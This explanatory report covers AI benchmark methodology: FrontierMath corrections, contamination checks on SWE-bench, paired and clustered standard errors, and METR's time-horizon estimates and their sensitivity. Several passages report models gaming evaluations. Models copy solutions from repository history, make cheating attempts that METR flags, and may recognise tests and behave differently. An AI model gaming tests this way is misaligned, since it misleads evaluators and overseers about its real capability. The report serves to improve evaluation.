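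Correcting the faults makes scores from before and after the correction no longer comparable. Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. For Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 of the original 50 problems as corrected and 7 as removed, which leaves 43. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the models' rankings stayed similar. The increase suggests that many of the errors had caused Epoch AI's grader to reject correct answers.

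GPT-5.2 scored 17% on the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports a score of 32% on the corrected version. OpenAI's model of 7 October 2025, apparently GPT-5 Pro, went from 13% to 20%, so GPT-5.2's lead grew from 4 points to 12. Comparing GPT-5.2's original score (17%) with the other model's corrected score (20%) would wrongly rank GPT-5.2 lower.

The increase may have been larger for stronger models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the correction, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% before it and 72.5% after. The two scores come from different sources, so the size of the increase is approximate. A chart that joined old and new scores would show a sudden increase in June 2026 that no new model had caused.

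Evaluators can avoid this by rescoring earlier models, although the work required depends on the type of error. In January 2026, Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 questions. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the answers it had stored. The other question was itself wrong, so Epoch had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%.

### Training on test material

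A model that saw the tasks or their solutions in training has an advantage that other models may lack. This problem, called contamination, is especially likely with SWE-bench because its tasks come from public software projects that many AI developers train on.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to get them to reveal what they had memorized. All three reproduced specific details of some tasks or solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the new rule for valid usernames and the exact lines of code that the fix changed. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them to the models it questioned, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

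GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't establish how many points each gained, which a comparison between them would require.

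One way to estimate the gain is to compare a model's score on tasks its developer could have seen with its score on tasks the developer couldn't have seen. FrontierMath allows this because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems available to OpenAI and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of the pattern expected from contamination. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The test can't rule out a small advantage, because there are few problems and one group may be harder than the other.

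Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocked access to that history and restricted internet use in an experiment, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor. These figures are second-hand, but a drop that large would be enough to change many rankings. The restrictions have to apply to every model, since one with internet access would have an advantage over one without.

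### Paired and clustered standard errors

Even when the conditions match, the gap between two models' scores could be due to chance. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark of 200 tasks, model A might solve 120 (60%) and model B 132 (66%).

| | A solves | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| B solves | 112 | 20 |
| B fails | 8 | 60 |

If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the 6-point gap would combine the uncertainty in both:

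√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.4 to +15.4 points. On this calculation, A could be the better model.

When the evaluator instead pairs the scores task by task, as Miller recommends, each of the 20 tasks that only B solved counts as +1, each of the 8 that only A solved counts as −1, and the other 172 count as 0. The average is still 0.06, but the standard error is now:

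√((28 / 200 − 0.06²) / 200) ≈ 0.026

The standard error is now 2.6 points, little more than half the previous figure, and the confidence interval of +0.9 to +11.1 excludes zero. A second check uses only the 28 tasks on which the models differed, which split 20 to 8. If the models were equally capable, each would have an even chance of winning any of these tasks, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.6% of the time.

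Pairing helps here because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their successes were unrelated, only B would succeed on about 53 tasks and only A on about 41, and the paired standard error would also be 4.8 points. The calculation therefore needs the result for each task, not just the published totals of 60% and 66%.

Both formulas assume the tasks are independent, which is often false. The original SWE-bench, for example, drew all its tasks from 12 software projects. A model that knows one project well will probably do well on many of that project's tasks, so ten tasks from the same project provide less information about general programming ability than ten tasks from different projects.

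Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the origin of the advice to use clustered standard errors for language models in such cases. The method itself is older and common in the social sciences. It adds a term for how tasks in the same group vary together:

clustered error = √(ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄))

Here *d* is the difference between the models on a task, *d̄* is the average difference, and *n* is the number of tasks. The sum covers every pair of different tasks *i* and *j* from the same group, counted in both orders. If B's advantage is above average on one task in a project and tends to be above average on the project's other tasks, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

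Suppose the 200 tasks come from 40 projects, five from each, and the score differences within a project have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2), or 1.34, from 2.6 to 3.5 points. The confidence interval becomes −0.9 to +12.9, which now includes zero. An evaluator who paired the scores but ignored the projects would have claimed a clear win for B without enough evidence. With only a dozen projects, the clustered standard error would itself be imprecise, and adding more tasks from the same projects would help little.

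### What evaluators should disclose

Most of these mismatches are easy to spot if the evaluator reports how the test was run, and current guidance recommends reporting much of the necessary information. The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the comparison, but recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model.

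Evaluators should record the provider, the reasoning effort, the state of the safeguards, the sampling settings that control randomness in a model's answers, and how they combined multiple attempts. They should report the results with a measure of uncertainty. If they adjusted the prompts, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Every benchmark should have a version number, which would help people avoid mixing old and new FrontierMath scores.

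To deal with cheating, the International Network recommends cutting off internet access unless the test needs it and using AI models to scan the transcripts. Evaluators should check a sample of the scanners' judgements against human ones, and report any signs in a model's output that it recognised the test as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

The document calls for evaluators to keep full logs, including each model's inputs and outputs, the grader's output and the version of the code. But if evaluators keep the results for individual tasks private, outsiders can't calculate a paired or clustered standard error, or rescore cheating attempts under a different rule.

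The document does not cover tests of AI agents, although many of its recommendations also apply to them. This is a substantial gap, since ARC-AGI-3, METR's software tasks and SWE-bench all test agents. For harness design and test environment setup, the International Network refers evaluators to other guidance, including NIST's draft guide (AI 800-2).

The International Network also draws on the NIST draft for three principles of test design: results should be comparable across models, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The first two can conflict, as the ARC-AGI-3 dispute shows. ARC Prize's Standard harness prioritizes comparability, while OpenAI's preferred settings are closer to how people use its models. An evaluator who can afford only one of these tests has to decide whether comparability or realism matters more, and should state that choice with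 the score.

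## Measuring capability by the length of tasks a model can complete

A percentage score depends on the tasks in the benchmark, as the correction of FrontierMath showed. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long skilled people need to do them, a unit that can carry over from one set of tasks to another. METR estimates each model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, then plots the horizons against release dates to see how fast they are growing.

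### From tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. The set includes them because models from before 2023 fail at almost anything longer. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task, for example, is to convert data to a new format by working out the rules from examples. The other seven are RE-Bench's eight-hour research problems.

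METR gives each task a human time, usually the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. It then chooses a harness for the model and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, and computes the score on a separate, larger set. In the 2025 study, each model attempted each task about eight times. METR now uses six runs per task, each with a limit on time and tokens. It uses keyword searches, language models and its own staff to flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores. All this usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

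METR counts every run as either a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets the pass mark at human level. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Many of the tasks come in families of similar tasks, and a few large families could dominate the result. METR therefore weights each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

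METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and fails:

success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, σ(*x*) means 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and the logarithms are natural. This is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores, with log *h* as the model's capability and log *t* as the task's difficulty. Fitting the curve gives the values of *h* and β that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the success probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by 2^β, so a larger slope β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer.

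The curve resembles those of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Those models normally infer difficulty from the test results, but METR bases it on how long tasks take humans. This gives an answer in hours but assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. Kwa and colleagues found that this logarithm explains about four-fifths of the variation in success rates, so the assumption is reasonable overall. It may fail over part of the range, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

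### Horizons at other success rates

Half the time is a low standard for most work. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success probability *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, so the horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.19 hours. A model with the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve has a longer 80% horizon.

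| | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 82% | 92% |
| Success on 3-hour tasks | 70% | 80% |
| Success on 12-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 48-hour tasks | 30% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 71 minutes | 3 hours |

The model with the flatter curve is less likely to complete short tasks but more likely to complete a 48-hour one. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

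The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, so it is not an independent measurement. If a model solves more of the very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks. One of the 2025 paper's main authors acknowledges this in a note for METR and would prefer a more flexible curve, but there are too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters.

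For the same reason, METR can't measure time horizons at much higher success rates. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original series. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of them, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning GPT-5 on the tasks it failed would therefore produce successes on only some of them.

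### From horizons to a doubling time

With a horizon for each model, METR fits a straight line through the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons:

log *h* = *a* + *b* × release date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. The doubling time *D* is (log 2)/*b*, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/*D*) each year, with *D* in days. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, which means the horizon grew by a factor of 2^1.76, or 3.4, each year.

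The first and last models in the series give a rough check on the fitted trend. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. That is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 193 days. This is slightly faster than the fitted trend because o3 was above the trend line, by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006).

Short doubling times can be misleading, because the same change in days has a much larger effect on the yearly growth factor. Cutting ten days from a doubling time of 207 days raises the factor from 3.4 to 3.6, while cutting ten days from one of 89 days raises it from 17 to 25.

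Kwa and colleagues calculated the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap. They resampled the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the runs on each task, 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days, which means growth by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 a year.

The slope of the line is more certain than the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a resample may happen to contain many tasks that are easy for models. All the models' horizons then rise together, which moves the whole line up but has much less effect on its slope. According to the METR note, the usual uncertainty for a single model is about a factor of two in each direction, so it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

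For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Without one, small differences in the data would give very different estimates of where the growth will stop, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

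### The original series and Time Horizon 1.1

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, where horizons also grew exponentially but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human completion times may explain the difference. SWE-bench's times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code, and they may understate the time a contractor would need, especially on the easier tasks. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

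METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 because few of its existing tasks were still too hard for the best models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, but attributes only a small share of the changes in models' horizons to the move.

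| Model | Original horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
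| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The additional long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon, which is still imprecise. According to a METR note, it was unclear from the original tasks whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Nearly every new value falls within the old interval, but the changes are not random. The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose, which makes the recent trend steeper.

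| Models included | Original doubling time | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth factor, original and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 and 3.6 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 and 6.9 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 10 and 17 |

The two calculations agree over the whole period partly because they use the same values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not rerun. For the later periods, METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The 89-day and 109-day doubling times therefore measure slightly different things. Changing the first year affects the result more than changing the set of tasks. With the new tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

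In March 2026, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the January figures. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

### The 16-hour limit

Even the enlarged set of tasks soon proved too easy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent jump could be real or a statistical artefact.

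The interval is lopsided because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures to limit the upper end. METR needs failures on long tasks, as well as successes, to estimate where a model's success rate drops below 50%. If a bootstrap sample left out several of the tasks Opus 4.6 failed, the fitted curve would not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task.

Data on human completion times are also weakest for long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks that drove the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

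On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR could still show that a model above that limit was better than older ones, but not by how much. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was no more usable, because it varied enormously depending on how cheating attempts were scored.

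The chart was incomplete as well as imprecise. METR has limited capacity and doesn't test every release. After the May update, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 still had no published horizon. A trend line fitted to the chart describes the leading models METR tested, which may not include the best model available at a given date.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. These abilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the paper's full title. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*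 (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued on tasks that software can check automatically, but models did much worse on a separate group of tasks that require judgement.

The most specific figures come from press coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

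These figures fit METR's earlier estimates for recent models. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. The 2025 trend, which starts from o3's 110 minutes and doubles every 207 days, gives only about 10 hours for the same month. A working week is about four times that, although METR changed the tasks in between, and the January change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

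METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Both news reports say its original chart showed a doubling every four months, which makes 3.6 months look like a small change. Four months is closer to the January figure of 131 days for models since 2023. 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is shorter than that figure but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The doubling times would have to cover the same period to show whether growth has sped up or slowed since January.

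The lengths of the new tasks matter just as much. Newsroom America describes the longest ones as "estimated" to take people far longer, and errors in those estimates would affect the newest models most, because only their horizons are long enough to depend mainly on these tasks. Suppose the best horizon rises from 5 to 40 hours in 11 months, which is three doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimated, the horizon has risen only to 20 hours, which is two doublings, or one every 5.5 months. The METR note already raised this problem for 2025, when most of the longer tasks also lacked measured human times.

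### What a horizon does not mean

A horizon of 12 hours measures the difficulty of tasks in hours of human work, though people often read it as the time a model can work unattended. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A long run by a model also isn't evidence of a long horizon. For example, METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share out the problems. Debugging a complex system is harder to share out, because each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

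An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day, because METR's human times come from people new to the work, and its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks.

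A longer horizon doesn't reduce the human workload proportionally. According to the METR note, some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to spot. A model whose horizon has doubled might need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

When METR applied the method to fields other than software, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR first estimated a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, and a ratio like that would mean a horizon of 3 to 7 minutes for computer use.

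Time horizons can also vary within a field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is close to the 50% success rate that defines METR's time horizon, on tasks much shorter than a working week, though OpenAI's tasks and time estimates differ from METR's. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

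In some data, human time doesn't predict model success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, and the METR note has no explanation for the lack of correlation.

The meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear as horizons grow. Most projects that take a person months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. According to the METR note, there is no right answer, because the tasks in METR's earlier sets were all self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person.

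## How time-horizon estimates change with the analysis

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy." The bootstrap behind that interval accounts for the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs, but not for the shape of the fitted curve or errors in the human times. METR and several outside analysts have varied these assumptions. Some of the changes move a recent model's horizon by 40%, but they move the long-run doubling time much less.

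### The penalty that flattened the curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software did not fit its logistic curves quite as intended. The method is meant to choose the horizon *h* and the slope β that make a model's passes and fails as probable as possible. The software instead maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the observed results. Subtracting a penalty like β² is called regularisation, and statisticians often use it to avoid extreme estimates when data are scarce. Here it favoured small slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat.

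Flattening a curve also moves its 50% point. For any given slope, the best-fitting logistic curve predicts as many successes in total as the model achieved. A flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, so it must predict more successes on long ones. In this invented example, a model attempts six tasks, each four times as long as the one before.

| Human time | Success predicted by the steeper curve | Success predicted by the flatter curve |
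|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 minutes | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| 16 minutes | 97.7% | 94.0% |
| 64 minutes | 90.5% | 85.2% |
| 4.3 hours | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| 17 hours | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Expected successes out of six | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| 50% horizon | 8.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% horizon | 2 hours 22 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |

The flatter curve raises the 50% horizon by about 40% and lowers the 80% horizon by a quarter, although the model's total score is the same. For a weak model, a flatter curve lowers the 50% horizon instead. Such a model fails most long tasks, so a curve that predicts a few successes on them must also predict more failures on short tasks.

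METR found this pattern in its own results. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. METR fixed the mistake by changing the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Because the error had inflated the newest models' 50% horizons most, it had made progress look slightly faster than it was.

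### Other curves for Opus 4.6

After finding one mistake, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Its March 2026 study focuses on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had tested. Because the model was closest to the limit of METR's tasks, its estimate depended more on the assumptions than other models' did. With the penalty removed, its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes.

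The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, but models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. Failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as failing one with a predicted 50% chance. A few such failures can flatten the whole curve. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence from long tasks to keep the curve steep.

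To show how failures on easy tasks affect the estimates, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was much steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially.

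Success on a five-minute task should be almost no evidence of whether a model can do 12 hours of work. The three-hour change in the estimate therefore comes from assuming that one simple curve fits both short and long tasks. Leaving out the 66 single-step tasks changed the results by less than 10%, so most of the distortion probably comes from failures on tasks of 1 to 15 minutes.

METR tried about ten other ways to fit the data. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, because people also fail about one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. Another uses a Weibull curve from survival analysis, which treats a failed task like a death. A third minimises squared errors, which limits the influence of a single surprising failure. The most flexible methods, such as a rolling average of the success rate on tasks of similar length, assume no formula. Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon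 of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

METR compared the methods by cross-validation. It removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted a curve to the rest, and predicted the model's results on the removed family. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each one adds more noise than information. METR's figures imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% less than the published value.

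That is a good but not decisive reason to prefer the lower figure. Several other methods, including the original, predicted almost as well. Cross-validation also tests predictions only on the kinds of tasks METR already has, so it can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than 30 hours.

### Private tasks only

About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five of the RE-Bench research problems in the current set. Models could have been trained on the solutions to these tasks, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10% in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

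The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems.

METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The RE-Bench tasks involve making a program or model as good as possible, and Opus 4.6 does well on such optimisation problems elsewhere. If they are legitimate, the private-only figure is the horizon for a slightly different mix of work rather than a correction for cheating. It also shows that five of the 228 tasks can account for nearly five hours of a model's estimated horizon.

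### Noise in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. To estimate how wrong these times might be, METR compared different people's times on the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with measured times. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the error, and under METR's noise model the geometric mean of four people's times would usually be within a factor of about 1.7. But Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and rely on a value supplied by an expert.

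Random errors in recorded task lengths bias the horizons of the best models upwards. Suppose many tasks truly take 8 hours and very few take 24. A task recorded at 24 hours is then more likely to be an 8-hour task with a slow participant or a bad estimate than a true 24-hour task, but a model that solves it gets credit for 24 hours of work. The 80% horizon is instead biased downwards, because a long task recorded as a short one adds failures at a length where the model should almost always succeed.

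To test whether overestimated task lengths explain the long horizons, METR first treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. Some stayed above 8 hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't be the only reason for long horizons. The cap doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task recorded as 6 hours.

The second test was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. METR multiplied the recorded times by random factors and refitted the curves, using 200 altered datasets for each level of added noise. It then fitted this equation to the results:

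horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(*b*λ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the noise already in the data. When λ is 0, the data are unchanged. When λ is −1, the equation gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, METR's result implies that doubling the noise multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.57. Removing the noise should therefore divide it by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

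The table compares the changes. Where METR gives only a percentage, it shows the horizon that the percentage implies.

| Change to the analysis for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Difference | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (corrected logistic curve) | 11 h 59 min | – | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | −25% | over 2 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% | about 1 h 35 min |
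| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% | about 50 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h | −10 to −15% | little changed |
| Noise removed with SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, and noise removed | 5 h 20 min | −55% | 1 h 1 min |

Most rows change one assumption, but the last changes two and gives less than half the published horizon. That estimate is still just inside the confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally give estimates within the intervals and that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty.

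Removing the noise also brought the estimates from the different curves much closer together. The logistic, Weibull and same-slope versions ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. This suggests that the earlier estimates differed partly because errors in the human times affect each curve differently.

SIMEX estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe the data with less noise. When METR added as much noise as it believed the data already contained, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR's best guess is that the leading models' 50% horizons should be reduced by about 30% to correct for noise, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, SIMEX made little difference to the 50% horizon.

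METR's study did not account for human attempts that failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis written under a pseudonym and dated 29 November 2026, found that including these attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa and colleagues had expected an increase. If this increase and a 30% reduction for noise could be multiplied together, they would nearly cancel out. The two analyses use different methods, so this is only a rough check, but it weakens the case for treating every published horizon as too high.

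ErnestScribbler also included the random uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons, which widened their confidence intervals by only 14%. Systematic error matters far more, because every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. METR's noise estimate implies a similar spread between people, a factor of about 2.2.

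Such an error is plausible because the contractors are an unusual group. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers. They are probably faster than typical engineers but, as METR acknowledges, slower than experts who already know the project. More data from the same contractors would not settle whether the horizons are too long or too short, because that depends on whose working time the horizons are meant to measure.

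### Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that difficulty has a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend to fit the results but never slope downwards, and fitted it to the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model. Nguyen and Fithian used one shape for all the models, so each model's results helped to determine it.

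The second statistical model also estimates a difficulty for each task. The time humans take predicts part of that difficulty, the task's family accounts for another part, and the rest is specific to the task. It also allows an AI model's repeated runs on the same task to be correlated. If runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. An eighth run on a task therefore adds little information to the first seven.

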